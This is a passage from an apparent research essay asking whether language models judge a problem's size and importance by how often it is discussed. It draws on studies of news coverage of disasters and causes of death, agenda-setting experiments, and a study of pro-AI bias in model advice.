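When *d* is 0.5, mentions understate the differences in size, so a reader should infer larger differences than the mentions suggest. When *d* is 1, mentions are useless for judging size. When *d* is above 1, the reader should guess that the less-discussed problem is larger. Similarly, Goldstein and Gigerenzer's rule reverses when recognized things tend to be smaller.

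Diseases A and B are an extreme case. A causes 100 times as many deaths as B but gets only 0.002 mentions per death, compared with 20 for B. The coverage rate therefore falls ten-thousandfold as deaths rise a hundredfold, which makes *d* equal to 2. A reader who had learned from cities to judge size by mentions would be badly wrong about these diseases.

### Coverage of disasters

Measured coverage rates show which of these cases is realistic. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 and found that the evening news on the main American television networks mentioned about 10% of them.

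A disaster that killed ten times as many people was about 10 percentage points more likely to appear on the news, after allowing for its type, country and date. But the networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters and less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage has to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcanic disaster to have the same chance of coverage, and that a disaster in Africa has to kill 45 times as many as a similar one in Europe.

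These ratios are less certain than they look. Deaths have a weak effect on coverage, so only a very large number of them can offset a moderate difference between types of disaster. If the effect of deaths were a tenth stronger, the figure of 38,920 would fall to about 15,000. The study also recorded only whether a disaster got any coverage, not how much.

Some of the variation in coverage comes from what else is in the news. A storm in India that killed 250 people made the American news in 1998. Another that killed 278 in May 1999 did not, because it struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. Disasters during the Olympic Games were about 5 percentage points less likely to get coverage. Such accidents of timing make *k* vary independently of *M*, so they make mentions a less reliable guide to size without biasing estimates. Differences in *k* between earthquakes and famines are more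 harmful, because they affect every comparison between the two.

Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, repeated the exercise with 3,769 disasters and 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much more often the sources mentioned a foreign country in the three days after a disaster there. Mentions rose by 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. They found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage increased substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people.

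The type, death toll and duration of a disaster together explained about 12% of the variation in coverage. Adding measures of how closely the affected country was connected to the country reporting on it raised this to 19%. According to the researchers' model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra coverage in the German media as one that kills 43 in Italy. In the Indian media, a storm that kills 45 people in Bangladesh gets about as much as one that kills 100 in Italy.

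A model that learns from many countries' news might average out some of these national ties, though English sources would still dominate most corpora. It couldn't average out the preference for earthquakes over floods, because Fetzer and Garg found roughly the same pattern across countries. Readers can still learn something from mentions if they compare disasters of the same type, such as two earthquakes, or if they know how much less coverage famines get and adjust for it.

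### Coverage of causes of death

For causes of death, the link between mentions and size is weaker still. Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, counted American media reports in 2003 on six hazards: SARS, bioterrorism, West Nile fever, AIDS, smoking and physical inactivity. Hazards that killed more people tended to get fewer reports. SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people in the United States but got over 100,000 reports, more than 8,000 per death. Smoking and physical inactivity killed nearly a million people and got far fewer reports.

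Six hazards are too few to establish a general rule, and a list that mixes new threats with old habits was likely to produce this result. The comparison also measures SARS by American deaths, although the disease killed nearly 800 people worldwide that year and could have killed many more. Some of those reports were about how large the epidemic might become, so they may have been a better guide to risk than to deaths.

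Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) used a different list of causes in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* and found no relationship between deaths and media coverage, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Tobacco got the least coverage of any cause on their list, though it accounted for nearly 16% of American deaths.

The most recent large comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). It covers 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, and counts articles about them in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. The table below shows some of the results for the *New York Times*. The percentages are shares of the total for the 15 causes, and the last column is the share of articles divided by the share of deaths.

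| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of articles | Articles relative to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents, excluding overdoses | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% (16 deaths) | About 12% | About 18,000 |

Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Heart disease killed about 43,000 times as many people as terrorism but got less than a quarter as many articles, so a death from terrorism got nearly 190,000 times as many articles as a death from heart disease. This gap is wider than the 224-fold one between conflicts in Israel and Myanmar. For heart disease and terrorism, *d* is about 1.1, which means that mentions fall slightly as deaths rise.

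The researchers' method of counting articles inflates the gap. In a document on the methods, Acisu (2025) explains that the counts include articles about terrorism in conflicts, so the calculation divides coverage of attacks around the world by 16 American deaths. The homicide search includes words such as "killing" and "execution", which also appear in reports about wars. However, the results hardly changed when the team searched more than 200 American news sources.

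Acisu also excluded articles that mention a cause only once, many of which are obituaries. That makes sense for a study of what the news covers, but a language model trains on the obituaries too. The exclusion removed a particularly large share of the articles on strokes, cancer and Alzheimer's disease, so the full volume of discussion is probably a little less skewed than the table suggests.

Isch's *Death in the news* covers a longer period, 1999 to 2020, and finds a smaller gap. It reports one newspaper article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Terrorism therefore received about 11,600 times as many articles per death as heart disease. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, put the number of articles in Isch's data at 823,406. The gap is probably smaller because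 the period includes the attacks of September 2001, which added thousands of terrorism deaths.

Isch also found that changes in deaths over time accounted for only about 2% of changes in coverage, so someone who noticed a sudden rise in articles about a risk would learn almost nothing about whether it was killing more people.

Counts going back to the 1970s show that newspapers cover causes of death out of proportion to how often they occur, and fiction does the same. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (*Hollywood's misrepresentation of death*, 2024) compared deaths in films with American deaths in 2021 and found that films greatly over-represent suicide and under-represent most of the leading causes.

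The kind of mention matters, however. The phrases that Hertwig and colleagues counted, such as "died from breast cancer", were a fairly good guide to actual death tolls across a varied list of causes. But an article on insulin prices mentions diabetes without reporting a death, and a thriller mentions murders that never happened. A model that gave more weight to reports of actual deaths could estimate tolls much better than one that responded only to the name of the cause. Whether models do this is an open question.

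### Hearing nothing

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now*, argues that even the absence of any discussion can be good evidence. If an earthquake had destroyed Lisbon last week, someone in London who follows the news would have heard about it, so if they have heard nothing, they can reasonably conclude that it didn't happen.

Goldberg sets conditions on this inference, which come to roughly the following:

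- Somebody whom the person relies on reports about such matters.
- Those sources would find out if the claim were true, and would publish it.
- Enough time has passed for them to do so.
- The person would have come across the report.
- The person has heard nothing.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the middle three. Let *h* be the probability that the person would have heard about the event if it had happened. Assuming that nobody would report an event that did not happen, hearing nothing multiplies the odds that it happened by 1 − *h*. The odds fall by 95% if *h* is 0.95, but by only 5% if *h* is 0.05.

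For someone who relied on American television news, Eisensee and Strömberg's figures suggest that *h* would be roughly 0.3 for earthquakes and below 0.05 for epidemics and food shortages, so that person could infer almost nothing from silence about an epidemic. These values are averages over disasters of all sizes. A catastrophe on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to make the news, so silence is much stronger evidence against an enormous disaster than against a moderate one.

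Goldberg's conditions fail badly for uncounted deaths. A journalist can visit a clinic and report ten deaths from a disease, but nobody can discover by visiting clinics that the disease kills 500,000 people a year. Finding that total requires adding up records, and where few deaths are registered there are few records to add up. The total would then go unreported whether it was 5,000 or 500,000, so the lack of a reported figure can't help a reader choose between the two.

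Discussion can also understate a harm when too little time has passed for its effects to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so a lack of reports of mass deaths in the years when asbestos use was growing fastest did not rule out a very large number of later deaths.

A report may also have appeared too late to be in a language model's training text, or the model may be unable to recall a report it was trained on. Recalling no reports is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an expert who follows the subject.

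### When a figure makes mentions redundant

The number of people wearing coats is a fair guide to the temperature outside, but not to someone who has just read a thermometer. Philosophers call this relationship screening off, a term that Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1956. One piece of evidence screens off another if it makes the other uninformative. A stated figure *S* screens off the volume of discussion when

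$$P(M \mid S, F) = P(M \mid S)$$

In words, once a reader knows the figure, learning how often people discuss the problem should not change the reader's estimate of its size.

An exact figure screens off mentions completely. Real figures contain errors, so mentions keep a little of their value. Suppose errors in the figure are independent of the coverage rate, and write *σ* for the standard deviations of log *M*, log *k* and the logarithm of the figure's error. The best weight on log *F* is then

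$$w_F = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{1/\sigma_M^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2 + 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

This table gives the weight when log *M* and log *k* both have a standard deviation of 1, as in the less favourable of the earlier examples.

| Typical error in the figure | Best weight on mentions | Effect on the estimate of 100 times as many mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | 0.50 | 10 times as high |
| A factor of 10 | 0.33 | 4.6 times as high |
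| A factor of 3 | 0.16 | 2.1 times as high |
| A factor of 2 | 0.08 | 1.4 times as high |
| 25% | 0.01 | 4% higher |

These weights are also the values that *c*, the exponent on mentions in the equation for the discussion hypothesis, would take in an ideal estimator. A *c* of 0.5 is therefore not a fault in a model that has no figures when coverage rates are like these, but it would be a serious fault in a model that has figures for each toll accurate to within 25%.

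The independence assumption fails for wars because reporters' access affects both the amount of coverage and the recorded toll. If two wars have the same recorded toll, the one with less coverage probably has more unrecorded deaths, so a careful reader should give it the higher estimate. Mentions are therefore still informative once the recorded toll is known, but the correction they justify is the opposite of the one the discussion hypothesis predicts.

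This suggests that sensitivity to frequency is a defect when, given the figures the model can recall, a magnitude estimate responds to volume in the wrong direction or more strongly than the remaining information in volume justifies. A positive *c* alone doesn't show a defect. A researcher also needs to know which figures the model can recall, how accurate they are, and how coverage rates vary for that kind of problem.

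A rule that always judged size by mentions might do well on average, but a model has less reason to use one when it can retrieve a reliable number. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's defence of heuristics as sensible tools for people short of time and knowledge depends on having nothing better. Retrieving a number takes a model only a few tokens, and once it has a reliable one, the condition for doing better with less knowledge no longer holds.

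### Four cases

If a model can't recall a death toll for either of two diseases, it can reasonably judge the one with more mentions to be deadlier, provided the diseases are similar enough to have similar coverage rates. Even then, its estimate is likely to be off by a factor of five or so if coverage rates vary as much as tolls do, and its answer should reflect that uncertainty. The model should not compare terrorism with heart disease this way, because news coverage doesn't show which kills more people and might suggest the wrong one.

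The clearest defect is failing to use a reliable figure that the model has learned. A model has this defect if it correctly recalls the tolls of A and B but answers B when asked which disease kills more people. Its answer follows the number of mentions, which the tolls should have made irrelevant. If the figures are accurate to within 25%, B's hundredfold advantage in mentions could justify raising its estimated toll by about 4% relative to A's, but B's estimate would have to rise a hundredfold to equal A's.

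The smaller models that Lehmann and colleagues tested came close to this mistake when they contradicted their own numbers. The larger models tended to fall back on surface cues when their numbers were unreliable, which is easier to justify under the criterion. If a model gives a different number each time someone asks, surface cues can still add information about size.

Even when a figure is disputed, mentions often add little to the available estimates. Suppose ten independent studies of a disease disagree, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two. Their average on a log scale is typically wrong by only about 24%, so mentions add almost no further information. If the studies share a source of error and are together only as informative as two independent ones, the typical error is about 63%, and a hundredfold difference in mentions would justify an estimate about 20% higher.

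Disputes also attract articles, so a contested problem is likely to have a high coverage rate whatever its size. A model's estimate of the problem's size should not rise just because the dispute is in the news.

The hardest case is a burden that nobody has measured and few people discuss. Suppose the typical toll in its class is 50,000 deaths a year, and this burden gets a hundredth of the usual mentions. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 5,000. But low coverage is weaker evidence of a small toll when no figure exists, because the conditions that keep deaths from being counted also keep them out of the news. If unmeasured burdens typically get a tenth of the usual coverage, this one gets a tenth of the mentions expected for its kind, and the estimate rises to about 16,000. Allowing for a factor-of-five error in either direction, the plausible range is roughly 3,000 to 80,000.

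A model that answered "a few hundred", or left the disease off a list of serious ones, would be treating the lack of discussion as much stronger evidence than it is. This can be a defect even though no figure was available to the model. Most things that nobody measures or discusses are small, though, so it would also be a mistake to assume that every neglected problem is a hidden catastrophe. Goldberg's inference is sound in a country where doctors certify nearly every death, because an unknown disease that killed 500,000 people a year there would be very hard to miss. A disease of that size could go unreported for years in a country where most deaths go uncertified.

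## From knowing the magnitude to judging importance

A model could correctly state that disease A kills 500,000 people a year and disease B kills 5,000, and still list B first when asked for the world's most serious health problems. The fourth premise of the objection from stated figures is that importance judgments follow the figures. This premise can fail because A never comes up as a candidate, or because both diseases come up and the model rates B higher.

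### Estimating, comparing and listing

| Request | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | "How many people does A kill each year?" | A number |
| Comparison | "Which is more serious, A or B?" | A choice between two named diseases |
| List | "What are the world's most serious health problems?" | The names, and then their order |

When a model is asked for an estimate or a comparison, the question names the diseases. When it is asked for a list, it has to produce the names itself, so volume of discussion can affect the answer most. The model can only weigh the diseases it brings up, and B's extra mentions make it more likely to bring up B.

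Suppose a model has learned every death toll and ranks the diseases it considers purely by deaths. When it makes a list, it always considers B but considers A only one time in ten. It will always choose A as the deadlier disease when someone names both, but it will leave A off nine lists out of ten. Mentions would then strongly affect its lists but not its comparisons, without changing the death tolls it has learned.

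A model can reduce this problem by listing many candidates before ranking them, and a user can remove it by supplying a full list of diseases. Neither step helps if the model includes A among the candidates and still ranks B higher. To find out which happened, a researcher could ask the model to compare A with B and to list the top diseases, once by deaths and once by importance. If the model picks A in both comparisons but leaves it off both lists, it failed to retrieve A when making the lists. If A heads the list of deadliest diseases but not the list of most important ones, the model is either applying a standard other than deaths or copying the emphasis of its corpus.

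### What voters name as important

Researchers have asked people similar questions since the 1960s. They use the term agenda-setting for how news coverage influences which problems people think are important, not what people think should be done about them.

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) was the first study to measure it. The researchers interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. This is a list request, because the voters had to come up with the problems themselves. The researchers also coded the political stories in nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes, which supplied almost all of the town's political news.

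The emphasis on each issue in major stories correlated at 0.967 with the emphasis in voters' answers. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters who leaned towards one candidate matched the news as a whole better than they matched the news about their own candidate, so they were probably not just repeating their own side's priorities.

A correlation of 0.967 is less impressive than it looks. The study lists only five main issues, such as foreign policy and civil rights, and a high correlation is easier to get with so few. It also compares totals for the whole town rather than each voter's answers with what that voter had read.

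McCombs and Shaw accept that the correlation doesn't prove influence, since voters and journalists might both have been responding to the same events. They reply that most voters had no other way to follow a national campaign. That seems right about the campaign but less convincing about the issues, because a family with a son in Vietnam did not need a newspaper to know that the war mattered.

The study also has no measure of how large each problem was, so it can't show whether voters' concerns followed coverage more closely than the problems' size would explain. Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) added such a measure, comparing coverage with both public opinion and the realities behind the issues. McCombs's later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, gives a correlation of 0.78 between news magazines' coverage in the 1960s and the public's answers to Gallup's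 question about the country's most important problem.

Funkhouser disputed the assumption that the media give a useful picture of what is really going on. His companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), concludes that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve attention when they received it. If public concern followed coverage even when coverage did not match events, that favours the discussion hypothesis for importance judgments. But deciding how much attention an issue such as civil rights deserved in a given year is much harder than counting deaths.

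### A disease with an official count

AIDS is a better test because the Centers for Disease Control reported the number of American cases throughout the 1980s. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, counted 6,694 stories about the disease in three major newspapers and on three television networks between June 1981 and December 1988. The six outlets together averaged about 14 stories a month before July 1985 and 143 a month afterwards.

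In July 1985, the public learned that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS. A month later, a dispute began over whether Ryan White, a 13-year-old with the disease, could attend school in Indiana. Doctors had already diagnosed more than 10,000 other people. Cases were rising fast, so coverage would probably have grown anyway, but a steady rise doesn't explain such an abrupt change. When the researchers tested several dividing points statistically, July 1985 split the period best.

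Stories about Hudson and White made up only a small part of the increase. Rogers and colleagues argue that the two cases changed how journalists saw the disease because they gave the epidemic an emotional meaning that the monthly statistics had not conveyed. If they are right, journalists had the stated figures for four years without basing their judgments of importance on them.

Rogers and colleagues also say that journalists drop an issue when they have nothing new to report, whether or not anyone has solved the problem, while scientific journals keep publishing on it. A disease that kills 500,000 people every year gives reporters little new to write about. A training corpus with a high share of scientific papers should therefore represent disease A more fairly than one of mostly news.

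### Experiments that changed the news

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) controlled which news stories people saw. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the previous evening's news on four consecutive days. They had secretly removed some stories and inserted others from an archive. In each experiment, one group saw, over several days, about 17 or 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence. In the second experiment, other groups saw stories about pollution or inflation.

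Viewers answered questions about eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last. Four questions about each problem gave an importance score from 4 to 20. This table shows how far the final scores were above or below those predicted from the first answers.

| Problem | Group that saw stories about it | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 |
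| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 |
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth place to second among the viewers who saw the defence stories. In the second, pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw the pollution stories. Inflation had little room to rise, since viewers already gave it an average of 18.5 out of 20.

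The groups had only 13 to 15 people each. The researchers assigned viewers to a version of the news by session rather than individually, so a few talkative people in one session could have affected several scores. One of the four questions asked how much viewers talked about the problem, so the measure of importance included discussion.

A more serious difficulty for the discussion hypothesis is that the inserted stories made claims about how large the problems were. They described Soviet superiority in tanks and poorly educated American recruits. Viewers who believed these stories learned that the problem was worse than it had seemed, so they had good reason to rate it as more important. The experiments show that coverage affects importance judgments, but they don't show that the amount of coverage does so when beliefs about magnitude stay the same. To separate these effects, the researchers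 would have had to ask viewers how large they thought each problem was.

Iyengar and colleagues checked whether memory explained the effect. Viewers who recalled more of the inserted stories did not raise their ratings more, and the correlations were slightly negative. This seems to count against the idea that people rate a problem highly because examples come to mind. But the questionnaire named all eight problems, so the result offers little evidence about which problems people would list unprompted. It does suggest that coverage can affect ratings even when people don't have to think of the problems themselves.

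The stories also changed the standards viewers used to judge President Carter. In the second experiment, ratings of his record on defence correlated at 0.88 with ratings of his overall performance among viewers of the defence stories, compared with 0.53 among the others. Similarly, if most articles about disease B describe dying children, readers might start to judge all diseases by the age of their victims. Discussion would then change how important they think each disease is, even if all their magnitude estimates remained correct.

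Iyengar and Kinder, in *News That Matters*, report more experiments of this kind and again conclude that issues become more important to viewers when the national news covers them at length. McCombs adds that people must also see the stories as relevant. His example is the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, where enormous coverage failed to persuade most Americans that the affair was a good basis for judging the president. Pretraining has no obvious equivalent of this condition, because it rewards a model for predicting the coverage of a scandal whether or not readers thought the scandal mattered.

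### Reasons to rank a smaller problem higher

A gap between importance and magnitude is not by itself an error. Suppose A mostly kills people in their eighties, who each lose about 7 years of life, while B kills young children, who each lose about 70. A then takes 3.5 million years of life annually and B takes 350,000. Counting severity this way reduces the gap between A and B from a hundredfold to tenfold.

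Tractability, or how much progress a given effort would bring, can reverse the order. If $10 million would prevent 0.1% of A's deaths or half of B's, it would save 500 people from A or 2,500 from B. Responsibility can matter too, since a government that approved the chemical causing B may owe B's victims more than it owes A's.

People who compare charitable causes often also ask how neglected a problem is, meaning how few resources already go to it. Neglect matters because funders tend to pay for the most promising work first, so each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. A common simplification is that progress rises with the logarithm of spending. The value of one more dollar is then

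$$V \propto \frac{M \times T}{R}$$

where *M* is the true magnitude, *T* is tractability and *R* is current spending. Doubling the spending on a problem halves the value of the next dollar.

Discussion and spending differ, but suppose for simplicity that spending is proportional to mentions. For a question about where to send an extra dollar, the right value of *c*, the exponent on mentions in the equation for the discussion hypothesis, would then be −1. If A and B were equally tractable, a dollar would do 10,000 times as much good against A, because A kills 100 times as many people and gets a hundredth of the spending.

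Nobody should take that ratio literally. A disease that few people have studied may need years of basic research before any money saves a life, so the first dollars can achieve less than later ones. Researchers may also write more about a disease when they are close to a cure, in which case discussion is partly a sign of tractability. Still, when estimating where more effort would help, a model should count discussion in a problem's favour only if it has a reason like these. Once it has information on severity, tractability and current spending, discussion should add very little, much as mentions add little to a magnitude estimate once an accurate figure is available.

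The wording of a request therefore matters, because "Which disease is more serious?" and "Which disease should get more money?" can have different correct answers. A model that answers B to both because people talk about B may be making a larger mistake on the second question.

### Whether widespread concern is evidence

Another possible defence of judging a problem's importance by how much people discuss it is that widespread concern is evidence that the problem matters. Philosophers call other people's statements about what is right or what matters "moral testimony", and they disagree about how far anyone should defer to it.

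The argument for deference is that other people can know morally relevant things that we don't. Someone who has nursed a relative through B may understand pain or humiliation that a death toll doesn't measure. If many such people say that B is worse than we would judge from the numbers, ignoring them would be arrogant. We accept advice on medicine and law from people with better judgment than ours, and it is not obvious why moral questions should be different.

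The argument against deferring to others is that a good moral judgment involves understanding the reasons for it. Someone who ranks B above A only because others do can't justify the ranking to the families of A's victims, and won't notice when the reasons stop applying, for example because someone has developed a cheap treatment for A. This objection is strongest for someone forming moral convictions, and weaker for a donor who has to choose today and knows that others have thought harder about the choice.

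Even if deference is sometimes right, the number of mentions in a corpus is a poor record of moral testimony. Someone who writes about a celebrity's illness isn't necessarily judging that the illness deserves priority. When people do express concern, they have rarely formed it independently. If 17 minutes of news can raise a problem several places in people's rankings, the concern of a million readers of the same coverage may provide only as much evidence as a few independent judgments. The people who know most about A may also write little.

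A model that has learned why people care about B could pass those reasons on, and a user could check them. This would make better use of testimony than a ranking alone would, provided the reasons affected the ranking and the model did not add them afterwards.

### Assistants that recommend AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) collected both lists and numerical estimates from the same models, though its subject is artificial intelligence as a field rather than social problems. The study put 100 requests for advice to 11 models, asking for the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups without mentioning AI.

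AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list of things to study or startups to found, in 61% of career lists and in 41% of investment lists. The researchers don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear. Their requests also asked for the top or most promising options "right now", and they cite another study that found this wording makes models recommend AI more often.

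They then compared the models' numbers with official records. In 2,004 American job records, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. For 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers changed only the title. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, whereas the recorded salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications awarded by AI programmes, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

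The salary result is open to doubt because the recorded figure is the prevailing wage, an official benchmark for an occupation in an area, and employers can pay more than that. The researchers matched jobs by occupation, state and wage level, so the benchmark would hardly differ between an AI job and its match even if the AI job paid much better. The models may have been partly right about actual pay. The degree counts avoid this problem, although the excess fell to about 15% for programmes with a record from the previous year.

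These findings fit the discussion hypothesis, since AI comes up constantly in recent text and the models both list it first and overestimate its numbers. But they don't test the hypothesis, because Trabelsi and colleagues didn't count mentions. The researchers suggest several other possible causes, which they didn't test either. Writers may say that AI is growing and pays well, and the models could have learned from those claims rather than from how often AI is mentioned. Later training on people's preferences may also reward advice that sounds ambitious. And many models receive instructions that describe them as AI assistants, which might make AI a more likely topic.

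Researchers could test the effect of later training by taking an open model family such as Olmo and comparing the model straight after pretraining with the finished assistant. If AI already dominated the lists after pretraining, later training could not be the main cause. They could also use the published corpus to check whether other heavily discussed fields get the same advantage.

The study doesn't directly test the fourth premise either, because it did not have the models rank the same jobs or programmes whose numbers they estimated.

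The title swap suggests a more direct test. A researcher could describe two diseases by their death tolls, the age of their victims, how treatable they are and how much funding they already get, then have the model rank them first without names and then with them. If B ranks higher only when it is named, the name may have supplied a fact that the researcher left out, or the model may only be responding to the 100,000 mentions. Repeating the test with many diseases that differ widely in how much they are discussed would help distinguish these explanations, because omitted facts should sometimes lower a much-discussed disease's rank as well as raise it.
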